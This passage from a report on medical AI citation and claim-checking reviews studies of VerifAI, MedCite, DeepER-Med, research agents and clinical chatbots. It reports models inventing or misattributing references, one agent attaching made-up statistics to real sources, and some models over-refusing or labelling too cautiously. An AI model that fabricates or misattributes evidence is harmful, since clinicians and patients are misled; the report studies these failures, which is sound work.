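DeBERTa did much worse on HealthVer, a collection of claims about COVID-19 taken from web search results and compared with statements from scientific papers. It was right on 52% of the claims. Always answering "no evidence" would have been right on 41.5%. DeBERTa came close to doing this, as it recognised only 29% of the supported claims and 27% of the contradicted ones.

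The abstract and discussion of the VerifAI paper state that the checker outperforms GPT-4 on HealthVer, but the paper's tables do not show this. They give HealthVer results only for two versions of the team's own model, which the text compares with an older small model that scored 39%. The paper compares the checker with GPT-4 only on SciFact. In a later test, reported in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026), GPT-4o scored 56.0% on HealthVer, which suggests that the claim would be wrong for GPT-4o at least.

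Kumar also found a flaw in SciFact, though it probably does not explain DeBERTa's drop. In the dataset's usual form, every claim labelled "no evidence" comes with a blank in place of evidence. A model can learn to look for the blank instead of reading, and then it fails on HealthVer, where such claims do come with text. A Mistral model that Kumar trained on SciFact fell from 87.6% to 48.9% in this way. Košprdić and colleagues had paired their claims with whole abstracts, so DeBERTa probably could not use this shortcut. More likely, it did not cope with the looser wording of claims from the web because it had learned from about a thousand carefully worded scientific claims.

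### The whole system on 178 questions

Košprdić and colleagues then ran the three parts together on 178 BioASQ questions, for each of which experts had listed exactly ten articles. GPT-4 Turbo judged whether VerifAI's answer reached the same conclusion as the answer an expert had written. The team ran the test twice, first giving the writing model the ten listed abstracts and then using VerifAI's own search.

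| Type of question | Number | Same conclusion, ideal abstracts | Same conclusion, own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 51 | 82% | 82% |
| A single fact | 49 | 86% | 73% |
| Short summary | 42 | 74% | 69% |
| List | 36 | 83% | 53% |
| All | 178 | 81% | 71% |

The search found none of the listed abstracts for 42 questions and only one for another 40. These misses hurt list answers most, because a system that misses the paper on one gene or drug will usually leave that gene or drug out of its answer.

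Answers to yes-or-no questions did not get worse, but the test cannot show why. Unlisted abstracts may have contained the same answer, or the model may have answered from its training and cited whatever it had received, as in the experiments on post-rationalization. A guess would also be right about half the time.

Even with the ideal abstracts, about one answer in five had a different conclusion from the expert's, so better search would not have removed all the disagreement. The scores are also uncertain because the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had written the answers that the model was trained to imitate, and it may rate answers that resemble its own more highly.

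The team also tested the checker, DeBERTa, on the claims in these answers. No experts had labelled the claims, so the team used labels from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. DeBERTa's labels matched theirs on 81% to 84% of claims, depending on which GPT model was used and which abstracts. This measures agreement more than accuracy, particularly as the team had reported that both GPT models were worse at the task than DeBERTa.

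DeBERTa was poor at detecting contradictions. When it marked a claim as contradicted, the judges agreed only 8% to 19% of the time, and it missed 56% to 78% of the contradictions they found. Contradictions are probably rare in answers that a model writes from abstracts it is given, and when a problem is rare, even a decent test raises mostly false alarms. This rarity doesn't explain why DeBERTa missed so many of the contradictions that were there.

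### Why it misses contradictions

One of DeBERTa's errors on SciFact involved a claim about semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. The claim was "The most prevalent adverse events to Semaglutide are cardiovascular". According to the abstract, the most common side effects were gastrointestinal, so the right label was "contradict", but DeBERTa predicted "no evidence".

The abstract never stated that cardiovascular events were not the most common side effect. Readers have to infer the conflict from the fact that if one kind of side effect is the most common, another kind cannot be. Most people do this without noticing. DeBERTa had to do it with an abstract full of doses, patient characteristics and changes in blood sugar and weight, and Košprdić and colleagues suspect that these details obscured the sentence that mattered. Contradictions also made up only 22% of DeBERTa's training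 data.

DeBERTa mislabelled six of the 27 contradicted claims in that test. It labelled two "no evidence", which at least warns the reader that something is wrong, and four "support". One of those four claims was that the genetic changes in metastases, the tumours that a cancer forms elsewhere in the body, closely resemble those in the original tumour. The abstract described the two as developing along separate paths. The model seems to have chosen "support" because the claim and the abstract shared most of their vocabulary.

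Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2024) noted in *Verif.ai*, an early report on the same project, that their checkers also coped badly when a number in the claim differed slightly from the one in the abstract, or when a few changed words reversed the meaning. These weaknesses are serious in medicine, where a claim can differ from its source only in the dose.

VerifAI reduces the damage by showing its evidence. It prints supported sentences in green and contradicted ones in red, and when the reader points at a sentence, it displays the most similar sentence from the cited abstract. In the semaglutide case, it would probably display the sentence about gastrointestinal effects, and the reader would see the mistake at once. But four of the six errors would have been printed in green, and readers are least likely to check the evidence for green sentences.

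### Newer models as checkers

Two studies from 2026 include a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5 from 2025. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the US National Library of Medicine, combined five biomedical collections into a test with 14,274 pairs of claims and articles. The large models, from the open-weight Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters to GPT-4o and GPT-5, averaged between 71.7% and 73.6%. Two ordinary models with 3 billion parameters scored about 51%. After training on 1.5 million claims that other models had written and labelled, these two models averaged about 73%.

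The trained small models' score of 73% probably understates their accuracy. Reviewers examined 200 of the models' errors and found that about 70% were not clear errors. In many cases the official label was debatable or wrong. For example, one claim listed four treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, of which the article covered two. The model answered "partial agreement", while the official label was neutral. If the same share held across all the errors in the test, the real error rate would be around 8%, not 27%. This is a rough estimate, since some answers counted as correct may also have matched a wrong label.

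Kumar's results for GPT-5 were much worse. It scored 76.9% on SciFact and 50.4% on HealthVer, below GPT-4o on both and slightly below VerifAI's checker on HealthVer. The main problem was excessive caution, as it labelled fewer than 9% of the supported claims in HealthVer as supported. But Kumar ran it with minimal reasoning, which may explain why Jin and colleagues found no such weakness. Organisations that use a general model as a checker should therefore test it with the settings and instructions they plan to use.

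General models sometimes judge a claim from their training rather than the evidence provided, which small trained checkers can avoid. Given the claim that statins raise cholesterol and no evidence, GPT-4o answered that the claim was refuted. That answer would help a patient, since statins lower cholesterol, but a checker is supposed to report what the source shows. A checker that relies on its training will sometimes approve a citation because the claim is true, even if the source doesn't support it.

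Training on claims from the same collection as the test helped more than model size. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Kumar trained on 1,008 HealthVer claims scored 66.0% on that collection, ten points more than GPT-4o. The ability to detect contradictions was the hardest to transfer from one collection to another. One small model scored 77 out of 100 for contradictions on HealthVer, where it had trained, and 29 on SciFact, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

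Neither study tested a model released in 2026. Current models very likely do better, especially if they reason before answering, but the labels are so noisy that the improvement would be hard to measure.

Even an imperfect checker can help decide which statements people should read. Jin and colleagues ran one of their small models on about 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines, each with a single citation. The model marked about 5% as contradicted by the cited article. Two reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32. Although most of the marks were false or unconfirmed, someone who reads only the marked statements will find a misreported source in about one of every three. For example, one guideline said that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit.

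### Citing while writing, or searching for sources afterwards

VerifAI's writing model adds references as it writes the answer. These point to the same abstracts the model was given, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that the answer came from them. However, the model can only cite what the first search found. If it adds a fact from its training, it has to leave the sentence without a reference or cite an abstract that does not quite fit.

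The alternative is to write the answer first and then search for a source for each sentence. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared both designs with a combination of the two. Their combined system retrieves documents and writes an answer with citations, as VerifAI does. It then searches again for each sentence, has a language model pick the documents that support that sentence, and merges these with the original citations.

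MedCite used two measures. The citation support rate is the share of citations that fully or partly support the sentence they are attached to. Citation coverage is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations taken together. The figures are for yes-or-no questions from BioASQ.

| Model | Design | Correct answers | Citation coverage | Citation support rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
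| Llama-3-8B | Cite while writing | 85% | 35% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | Write first, find sources after | 72% | 65% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B | MedCite | 85% | 75% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | Cite while writing | 93% | 54% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Write first, find sources after | 88% | 80% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | MedCite | 93% | 85% | 84% |

Writing the answer before searching for sources produced much better citations but worse answers. Without documents, the model made more mistakes, and the later search still found papers that supported what it had written. An answer can be wrong even if every sentence has a sound source, for example when the sentences are true but don't answer the question. On a second set of questions, GPT-4o was 51% accurate when it wrote first and 76% accurate when it had documents.

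MedCite avoids this trade-off because it changes only the citations and leaves the answers the same as in the rows for citing while writing. Its citations, like those added afterwards, are still biased towards papers that agree with the answer. It also depends on how well a small model follows instructions. UltraMedical, an open-weight medical model, answered 75% of the questions correctly with retrieved documents alone, but only 63% when it also had to cite.

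The second search works best if it starts from exact words. For a sentence about chlorotoxin, the search by meaning returned a paper that did not support it. The paper was about calitoxin, a different toxin whose name an embedding model represents as close in meaning. Wang and colleagues got their best results by using keywords to make a long list and then ranking it by meaning.

A language model judged support in this study, and the team compared several possible judges with doctors. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On whether a sentence had full support, the doctors agreed with one another at 0.83. Two small general models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with the doctors at about 0.6, and GPT-4o at 0.41. Two specialised medical models scored below 0.3, so medical training alone evidently does not make a model a good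 judge. Even the best judge often disagreed with the doctors, so the percentages in the table are less certain than they look.

### Searching more than once

A single search often fails, as it did for 42 of VerifAI's 178 questions. Some newer systems check what they have found and search again. *MedTrust-RAG* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker before the writing model. The checker reads the retrieved documents and, if they are insufficient, describes what is missing so that the system can search for it, up to three times. This method raised average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions by 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points over the best ordinary retrieval method.

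If the checker still finds the evidence insufficient after every search, MedTrust-RAG answers from what the model learned in training. This helps in an exam, where a blank scores nothing. In a clinic, the system should at least tell the reader that the answer isn't based on retrieved evidence.

*DeepER-Med* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) goes further by planning its own research. It is built from language models that act as agents, meaning they choose which tools to use and in what order. One of the researchers' questions was about the earliest signs of macular telangiectasia type 2, an eye disease, on medical images. The system first identifies which kinds of imaging are relevant, then looks up what each one shows, and finally works out which signs come first. It can search PubMed, full papers, a register of clinical trials and a database of links between diseases, drugs and genes. It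 screens the results for relevance and quality before another model writes the report.

The system copies its references from the databases, so the cited works exist. If a language model adds a claim from its training, the system keeps it only if a later search finds support. This step has the same weakness as writing first and searching afterwards.

Eleven experts compared DeepER-Med with OpenAI Deep Research, OpenEvidence and Google's AI Mode on 100 research questions that the experts had written. They rated 77 of DeepER-Med's answers as highly accurate, compared with 69 for the best of the other systems. They rated its references as highly relevant for 81 questions, compared with 59 for the best of the others. The experts did not know which system had written which answer, but many of them co-wrote the paper, and the team had rearranged all the answers into DeepER-Med's format. An outside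 group might well find a smaller advantage.

Clinicians also gave the system eight cases from a tumour board, a meeting where specialists decide how to treat patients with cancer. Its conclusions matched the board's in seven cases. The clinicians considered its evidence complete in five cases and partial in three, and in two of those three it still reached the board's conclusion. Eight cases are enough to show that such a system can be useful, but too few to estimate how often it would be wrong.

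When a system searches repeatedly, an early mistake can spread. If the system misreads the question, it will look for the wrong papers, summarise them correctly and use the summaries to plan the next search. If an answer takes five steps, each goes right 95% of the time and no later step corrects an error, all five go right only 77% of the time. The final report may still look well supported, because each reference fits the sentence next to it. DeepER-Med is designed to prevent this with fixed criteria for which evidence to include, and its plan of sub-questions lets a reader see where the research went wrong. The experts still found answers that listed studies without connecting them, and others in which old, much-cited papers crowded out newer findings.

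DeepER-Med meets the demand for sources but not for control, because it sends its questions to hosted models from OpenAI and Google. VerifAI meets both demands, but with a simpler search and a much weaker model. A hospital could in principle run DeepER-Med's steps with open-weight models on its own computers, but each question would need many model runs, and the hospital would need its own copies of the databases.

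## How often the cited papers exist and support the claims

DeepER-Med copies its references from databases, but a general chatbot often writes them itself, even after a web search, so they can be wrong in more basic ways.

A fabricated reference names a paper that does not exist, though its authors and journal look believable. A misattributed reference may give the correct title of, for example, the Danish study of exercise and pre-eclampsia, but the PMID of another paper, such as one on heart valves. An answer may also cite the Danish study correctly in every detail but claim something the study does not show.

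Software can find fabricated and misattributed references by looking up each PMID and comparing titles, but a person or a model has to read the paper to check whether it supports the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a list of citations often shows only whether the source exists, and not always reliably. A paper can also support the claim but be poor evidence.

### Invented papers and wrong numbers

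By 2023, chatbots were notorious for inventing medical references, and most had no search tool. The problem was still severe in January 2024, when Wu, Wu and colleagues asked four models without search to support their medical answers with web links (*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, 2024). The share of links that worked ranged from 41% for Google's Gemini Pro to 69% for GPT-4.

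Dead links may once have worked, so the researchers looked for a sample of them in the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. It had copies of at most 6.5% of any model's dead links. The models probably invented most of the others, which would mean that more than half of Gemini Pro's links never existed. But 99% of the links from GPT-4 with web search worked.

Some papers still test models without search. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which covers neurocritical care, describes its set-up as a baseline that does not reflect optimised systems. Tests with search are more informative about the tools people use now.

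In 2026, Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 review articles on cardiology with web search switched on, and compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references were problematic, compared with 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reviews averaged about 30 references, so a typical review by GPT-5.5 would contain three or four problematic ones, and a review by either of the other models about nine.

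Of the problematic references, 77% were misattributed, with a valid PMID that led to an entirely different article, and only 0.6% were fabricated. If the three models gave similar numbers of references, about 1,900 of the 8,050 were problematic, including roughly 1,450 that were misattributed and about a dozen that were fabricated.

A wrong PMID is a simpler fault than the new danger Yesil Science describes, which is citing real papers for claims they never made. The intended paper may well exist and support the claim, and a reader can often find it by its title. A likely cause is that the model still writes the digits itself, even when a search has found the right paper. If so, having software insert the PMID, as Bašaragin and colleagues suggested, would remove most of these errors.

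The error rate did not differ significantly between topics with many publications and topics with few, but the result only just missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (P = 0.052), so there may well be a difference. Yesil Science nevertheless concludes that popular topics are just as prone to errors.

Shin and colleagues also tested an automated check, in which a language model verifies each reference in steps. Experts had found problems in 62 of 270 references. The check caught 60 of the 62, including every fabrication and misattribution, and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 good ones. This is far better than VerifAI's checker did at finding contradictions, probably because matching a number to a title is much easier than judging whether an abstract establishes a claim. The test covered only cardiology, but the check is accurate enough to run on every answer before the reader sees it.

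Other studies have found more invented references. Shi, in *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, compared six AI systems that write medical research papers and reported that 2.9% to 36.8% of their references were hallucinated. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, GPT and Gemini drafted updates to a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. GPT's drafts included 12 studies that did not exist and consistently swapped the first and last authors of real ones.

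The same drafts show why checking that a cited paper exists is not enough. GPT took the wrong data from a study in 15 instances and reported 16 of 26 specific study results correctly, while Gemini reported 20 of 23 correctly. A PMID check would not catch a wrong survival figure attributed to a real study.

### Invented references in published papers

A system that takes its references from PubMed avoids inventing papers, but the papers it retrieves can contain invented references. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University scanned 2.5 million articles in PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 articles. That is about one in 24,000 references checked.

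The share of PubMed-indexed papers with fabricated references has risen quickly. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports one paper in 2,828 for 2023, one in 458 for 2025, and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold rise since 2023. The analysis team's letter to *The Lancet* reports a twelvefold rise, which appears to be based on a count of references instead of papers.

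According to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, a reference counted as fabricated if its title was in none of four databases, including PubMed and Google Scholar. A reference with an invented title and another paper's PMID is fabricated by this definition, but a test that starts from the PMID might class it as misattributed. Differences in how studies test references may explain some of the difference in their results.

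The audit probably missed some fabricated references. According to Practical Neurology, it left out references without PubMed identifiers, and the team estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated but not how many fabrications it had overlooked. The audit also could not determine the cause. Possible causes include careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made papers.

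Suppose a review article states that a drug is safe in pregnancy and cites a study that doesn't exist. A system that reads the full text can repeat the statement and cite the review. The review is real and contains the statement, so the answer passes every check of whether the cited paper exists and supports the claim. Only a reader who looks up the review's own reference will find that the study doesn't exist.

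The risk to any single answer is small for now. At the early 2026 rate, an answer that cites ten new papers has about a 4% chance of including one with a fabricated reference, and that reference would matter only if the answer relied on the sentence it was cited to support. But according to the University of Eastern Finland, other articles have already cited some of the fabricated references, and systematic reviews that inform care include some too. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles.

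### Scoring support in a four-sentence answer

Researchers use several scores to measure how well citations support an answer's claims, and the same answer can do well on one and badly on another. In an invented example, an answer about exercise and pre-eclampsia cites the three real studies.

| Sentence | Study cited | Does it support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A Danish study found no significant link for up to 270 minutes of activity a week. | Danish | Yes |
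| | New Haven | No |
| 2. In that study, more than 270 minutes was associated with a higher risk of the severe form. | Danish | Yes |
| | Amsterdam | No |
| 3. In a study from the New Haven area, women who exercised regularly had a higher risk. | New Haven | No, it contradicts it |
| 4. A study from Amsterdam found no difference. | None | – |

Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, use MedCite's two scores in slightly different form and add a third for contradictions:

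citation coverage = sentences with at least one supporting citation / all sentences

citation support rate = supporting citations / all citations

citation contradict rate = contradicting citations / all citations

SourceCheckup, an automated test from Stanford, uses two other measures. Statement-level support is the share of statements supported by at least one source anywhere in the answer. Response-level support is the share of answers in which every statement is supported.

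| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to papers that exist | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Citation coverage | 2 of 4 sentences | 50% |
| Citation support rate | 2 of 5 citations | 40% |
| Citation contradict rate | 1 of 5 citations | 20% |
| Statement-level support | 3 of 4 statements | 75% |
| Response-level support | 0 of 1 answers | 0% |

SourceCheckup gives credit for sentence 4 because the Amsterdam study appears elsewhere in the answer, while BioGen gives none because the sentence itself has no citation. SourceCheckup's rule is lenient toward systems that misplace references, but it allows a fair comparison with systems that list all their links at the end.

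A citation support rate means little without coverage, because a developer could raise the rate to 100% without changing the text, by deleting the three citations that do not support their sentences. Coverage would remain at 50%. Sentence 3 would still be false, but readers would have lost the reference they could use to discover the error.

### SourceCheckup's results

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 medical questions. The defibrillator and gambling examples came from the same project. The test has five steps:

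1. GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page.
2. The system under test answers it and lists its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements. For example, a sentence that gives the share of men and of women with a certain gene variant who develop iron-overload disease becomes two statements.
4. A program downloads the sources.
5. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. An answer with three statements and two sources needs six comparisons.

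Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of the answers contained at least one statement that no source supported. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

The 2024 version of the study covered five earlier models and 1,200 questions. GPT-4 with web search made about six statements per answer, and sources supported 69% of its statements. If the unsupported statements had been spread randomly across answers, only about 11% of answers would have been fully supported (0.69⁶ ≈ 0.11). The actual figure was 54%, so the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in certain answers.

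One reason is that over 20% of the answers had no sources, even though the researchers had asked for them, and every statement in such an answer counts as unsupported. If those answers were of typical length, then among the answers with sources, roughly 87% of statements and 68% of whole answers had full support. These figures are much better than the headline ones, so a simple remedy is to reject any answer without sources.

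Support also depended on the type of question. The cited sources fully supported nearly 80% of the answers by GPT-4 with web search when the questions came from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, but only around 30% when they came from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. One page often answers a Mayo Clinic question completely, while the Reddit questions are open-ended and draw on several subjects. The Reddit questions are also closer to what a worried patient would type.

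Doctors reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with web search that the program had marked as unsupported, and agreed with the program on 105 of them. So its "unsupported" labels were usually right, at least for this system.

Human authors also make many citation errors. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, by Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu, gives an estimate that 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate, so a system that supported every statement would do better than the literature it draws on. The 25% isn't directly comparable with SourceCheckup's rate, which counts statements in answers rather than citations in papers.

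### What experts found in 2025

TREC is a long-running series of evaluations in which research teams test their search systems on the same task. For TREC's main BioGen task in 2025, systems answered 30 questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, such as which tests can confirm a urinary tract infection. Answers were limited to 250 words and three PubMed citations per sentence. Experts fully judged 17 entries, including the organisers' baseline.

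Citation support rates ranged from 23% to 92%, with a median of 69%. Nearly all the entries retrieved abstracts and wrote from them, so retrieval alone does not determine how good the citations are. The table shows five of the entries.

| Entry | Acceptable answers | Coverage, experts | Support rate, experts | Support rate, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 8B | 100% | 74% | 92% | 98% |
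| dal, DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 85% | 86% | 97% |
| UAmsterdam, Llama 70B | 100% | 88% | 79% | 98% |
| GEHC | 80% | 50% | 52% | 94% |
| uniud, Llama 8B with keyword search | 97% | 33% | 29% | 77% |

The uniud entry shows most clearly why a system shouldn't be judged by its answers alone. Experts accepted 29 of its 30 answers, although an answer only had to address the question at least partly to be accepted. Only 29% of its citations supported the sentences they were attached to. About 74% of the papers it cited were relevant to the topic, so a reader who glanced at the titles would have seen little wrong. Its answers covered about 29% of the points that experts considered necessary, but only 8% when points without supporting evidence were excluded.

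The two UAmsterdam entries show the trade-off between the scores. The smaller model's citations were more often right, but more of the larger model's sentences had a supporting citation. A reader who wants to verify a whole answer would probably prefer the larger model.

### Automatic judges are kinder than experts

The organisers also had a language model, Llama 3.3, judge the same citations. Its support rates were higher than the experts' for all 17 entries, averaging 89% compared with 63%. UAmsterdam's larger model, for example, got 98% from Llama 3.3 and 79% from the experts.

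Gupta and colleagues observe that the automatic citation scores broadly match the expert ones. That seems right for the extremes, but the automatic scores miss some differences between entries. GEHC's entry scored about as highly on the automatic measure as several entries whose citations experts rated far better. An organisation that relies on automatic scores could easily choose a system with worse citations.

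This result is hard to reconcile with SourceCheckup, where GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus on 88% of pairs. The two studies used different models as judges and gave them different instructions, and the sources were mostly web pages in one study and abstracts in the other. An automatic score is only as reliable as the comparison with experts used to validate it, and that comparison may not hold for a new kind of source.

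### Papers that disagree

BioGen also asked systems to find papers that contradict a given sentence, to test whether they can protect readers from a one-sided choice of sources. The organisers supplied 194 sentences from expert-written answers, such as a statement that meditation can lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. For each sentence, systems could name up to three new supporting papers and up to three contradicting ones.

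Experts judged 244 abstracts for ten of the questions. In the best entries, 68% of the papers offered as support did support the sentence at least partly. The best equivalent score for contradicting papers was 8%, from the organisers' simple baseline. For recall, a system scored a point for each sentence where it found at least one contradicting paper, and the best average was 10%.

The scoring makes the task look somewhat harder than it is. The formula gives zero to any sentence that no judged paper contradicts, whatever the system does, and many well-established sentences may have no contradicting paper. Even a perfect system could not have reached 100%. But the low precision is a real failure, because more than nine in ten of the papers the system offered as contradictions did not contradict the sentence.

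The organisers' sample answer, on whether enlarged tonsils affect how a child's teeth meet, shows what a good system should do. It states that most studies find a link, citing two papers, and then cites another study that concluded tonsil size is not a risk factor. A system could leave out that last study and still score 100% for support and coverage.

### Research agents

Research agents search many times and write long reports with dozens of references. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 general research questions, few of which would resemble a clinical question. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supported the claim's facts.

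For the 11 leading closed models, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of the citations supported the claims. For GPT-5.4, a typical case, all links worked, 94% of the pages were relevant and 48% of the claims were supported. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support rate. The three open-weight models often failed earlier, producing a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

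More searching made the citations worse. The researchers varied how many times two models could use their search tools.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. This is plausible, but the test may account for part of the fall. When several sentences in a passage shared one citation at the end, the program applied it to all of them. A longer report with sparser citations would then fail more often, even if the citation was only for the last sentence. The fact check also relied on a language model, which the team had calibrated on 50 to 100 judgments. The decline for GPT-5.4 is probably too large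 to be an artefact, but 17% is a doubtful estimate of how often its sources supported its claims.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research agents to find where errors began. In such a system, one model may summarise web pages, another may turn the summaries into notes, and a lead model may write the report from those notes. The researchers compare this to a game of telephone because a fact or its reference can get lost each time one model passes text to the next.

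They measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that have a supporting one. On 20 questions, Nvidia's AI-Q reached 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%. All three ranked near the top of a public leaderboard for report quality, which again shows that the quality of the writing is a poor guide to the quality of the references.

The low scores have different causes. About 69% of the errors in AI-Q's reports involved citations, for example when the lead model used a fact from its notes but dropped the reference. Such a sentence may be true, and its source may be in the system's records. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers cannot open. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small open-weight model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. It repeatedly made up precise statistics and attached them to real sources that did not contain them. This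 is the most dangerous of these failures because an exact figure with a reference looks trustworthy.

The models that summarised one document at a time made few mistakes, from 1% of sentences in MS-Agent to 15% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, the mistake rate was 62% for summaries that combined several documents and 71% for the notes written from them. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's lead model the original excerpts in place of the notes. In a separate test, they added an instruction not to use uncited information. On 50 questions, each change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors were three to four points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but neither change made the reports noticeably worse.

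These two studies used general questions, but Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested medical writing in *MedProbeBench*. They had 17 systems each write reference chapters on 50 types of tumour, then compared the chapters with the World Health Organization's expert-written classification of tumours. The best system, MiroThinker-v1.5-pro, scored 0.631 out of 1 overall. It scored higher for the quality of the text (0.772) than for evidence (0.570).

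One of the evidence scores, "factual consistency", reached 0.97, but it measured only whether a cited page was accessible and on the same or a closely related topic. The name is misleading, and a hospital that saw 97% in a sales brochure could easily take it for the share of claims with support. The comparable score in the study by Onweller and colleagues is for citing relevant pages. Leading models scored up to 96% on it, but many of those citations then failed the fact check.

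Another score, for search effectiveness, measured whether systems found the same references as the experts:

search effectiveness = 0.6 × share of expert references found + 0.4 × quantity score

The quantity score reaches 1 when a system lists as many references as the experts did, whether or not they match. A system that listed enough references, none matching the experts', would therefore score 0.40 overall. The best system scored 0.496, which could mean it found as few as 16% of the experts' references. Some of the references that didn't match may have been just as good, because several studies often support the same fact, but the benchmark did not test whether they supported the claims.

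## Whether answers with sources are more accurate

Companies that sell AI tools to doctors present cited literature as a way to prevent errors as well as find them. Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, writes that OpenEvidence, Doximity and UpToDate market their products as a remedy for the hallucinations of general models. In June 2026, a team led from NYU Langone Health reported that general models gave better answers than two of these tools. Later that month, a second group reported the opposite.

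### When a search helps and when it hurts

The clearest test of whether sources improve accuracy is to give the same model the same questions with and without documents. In the MedCite experiments, both Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o answered more questions correctly with documents than without them.

A search can also make answers worse. Eric Oermann, who directs the Health AI Research Lab at NYU Langone, told Palmer that systems answering from retrieved documents can pick up the wrong references. Models tend to follow the documents they receive, even false ones, as they did in the altered-date experiment by Abbas and colleagues.

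Whether a search pays off depends on how good it is and how much the model already knows. Suppose that a model answers 90% of questions correctly from its training, 95% when it receives the right documents, and 70% when it receives misleading ones. If the search finds the right documents for a share *r* of the questions:

accuracy with search = *r* × 95% + (1 − *r*) × 70%

Accuracy with search exceeds 90% only if the search succeeds on more than 80% of the questions. For a weaker model that scores 70% alone, 90% with the right documents and 60% with misleading ones, search improves accuracy if it succeeds on more than a third of the questions. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a clinical tool with a mediocre search could be less accurate than a strong general model.

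### The Nature Medicine comparison

Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, a chatbot from the publisher of the clinical reference work UpToDate. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026 and used three tests:

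- 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
- 500 items from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations from OpenAI. The system writes the next reply, and a grader marks it against criteria that physicians helped to set.
- 100 real queries that clinicians had sent to NYU Langone's private version of GPT. Twelve clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three of the twelve scored each answer.

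The researchers added Google's AI-generated search summaries to the third test because clinicians often see them. The exam and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the scores for real queries come from the review file that the journal published with the paper.

| System | Exam questions | HealthBench (0–100) | Real queries (1–4) |
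|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The gap varies a lot between tests. OpenEvidence was three questions behind Claude on the 500-question exam, but more than 14 points behind on HealthBench. On the real queries, its weakest score was for clarity, at 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four, the other three averaged about 3.37, so a good part of its deficit came from how it wrote. Vishwanath and colleagues also concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge.

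All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. They agreed much less on the scores for individual answers, with a reliability coefficient of 0.10 to 0.20 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), although most disagreements were by one point. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact scores. The team found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations, but 100 questions are too few to detect a difference in rare errors. UpToDate's tool declined to answer 19% of the queries, while the general models and OpenEvidence declined 1% to 3%.

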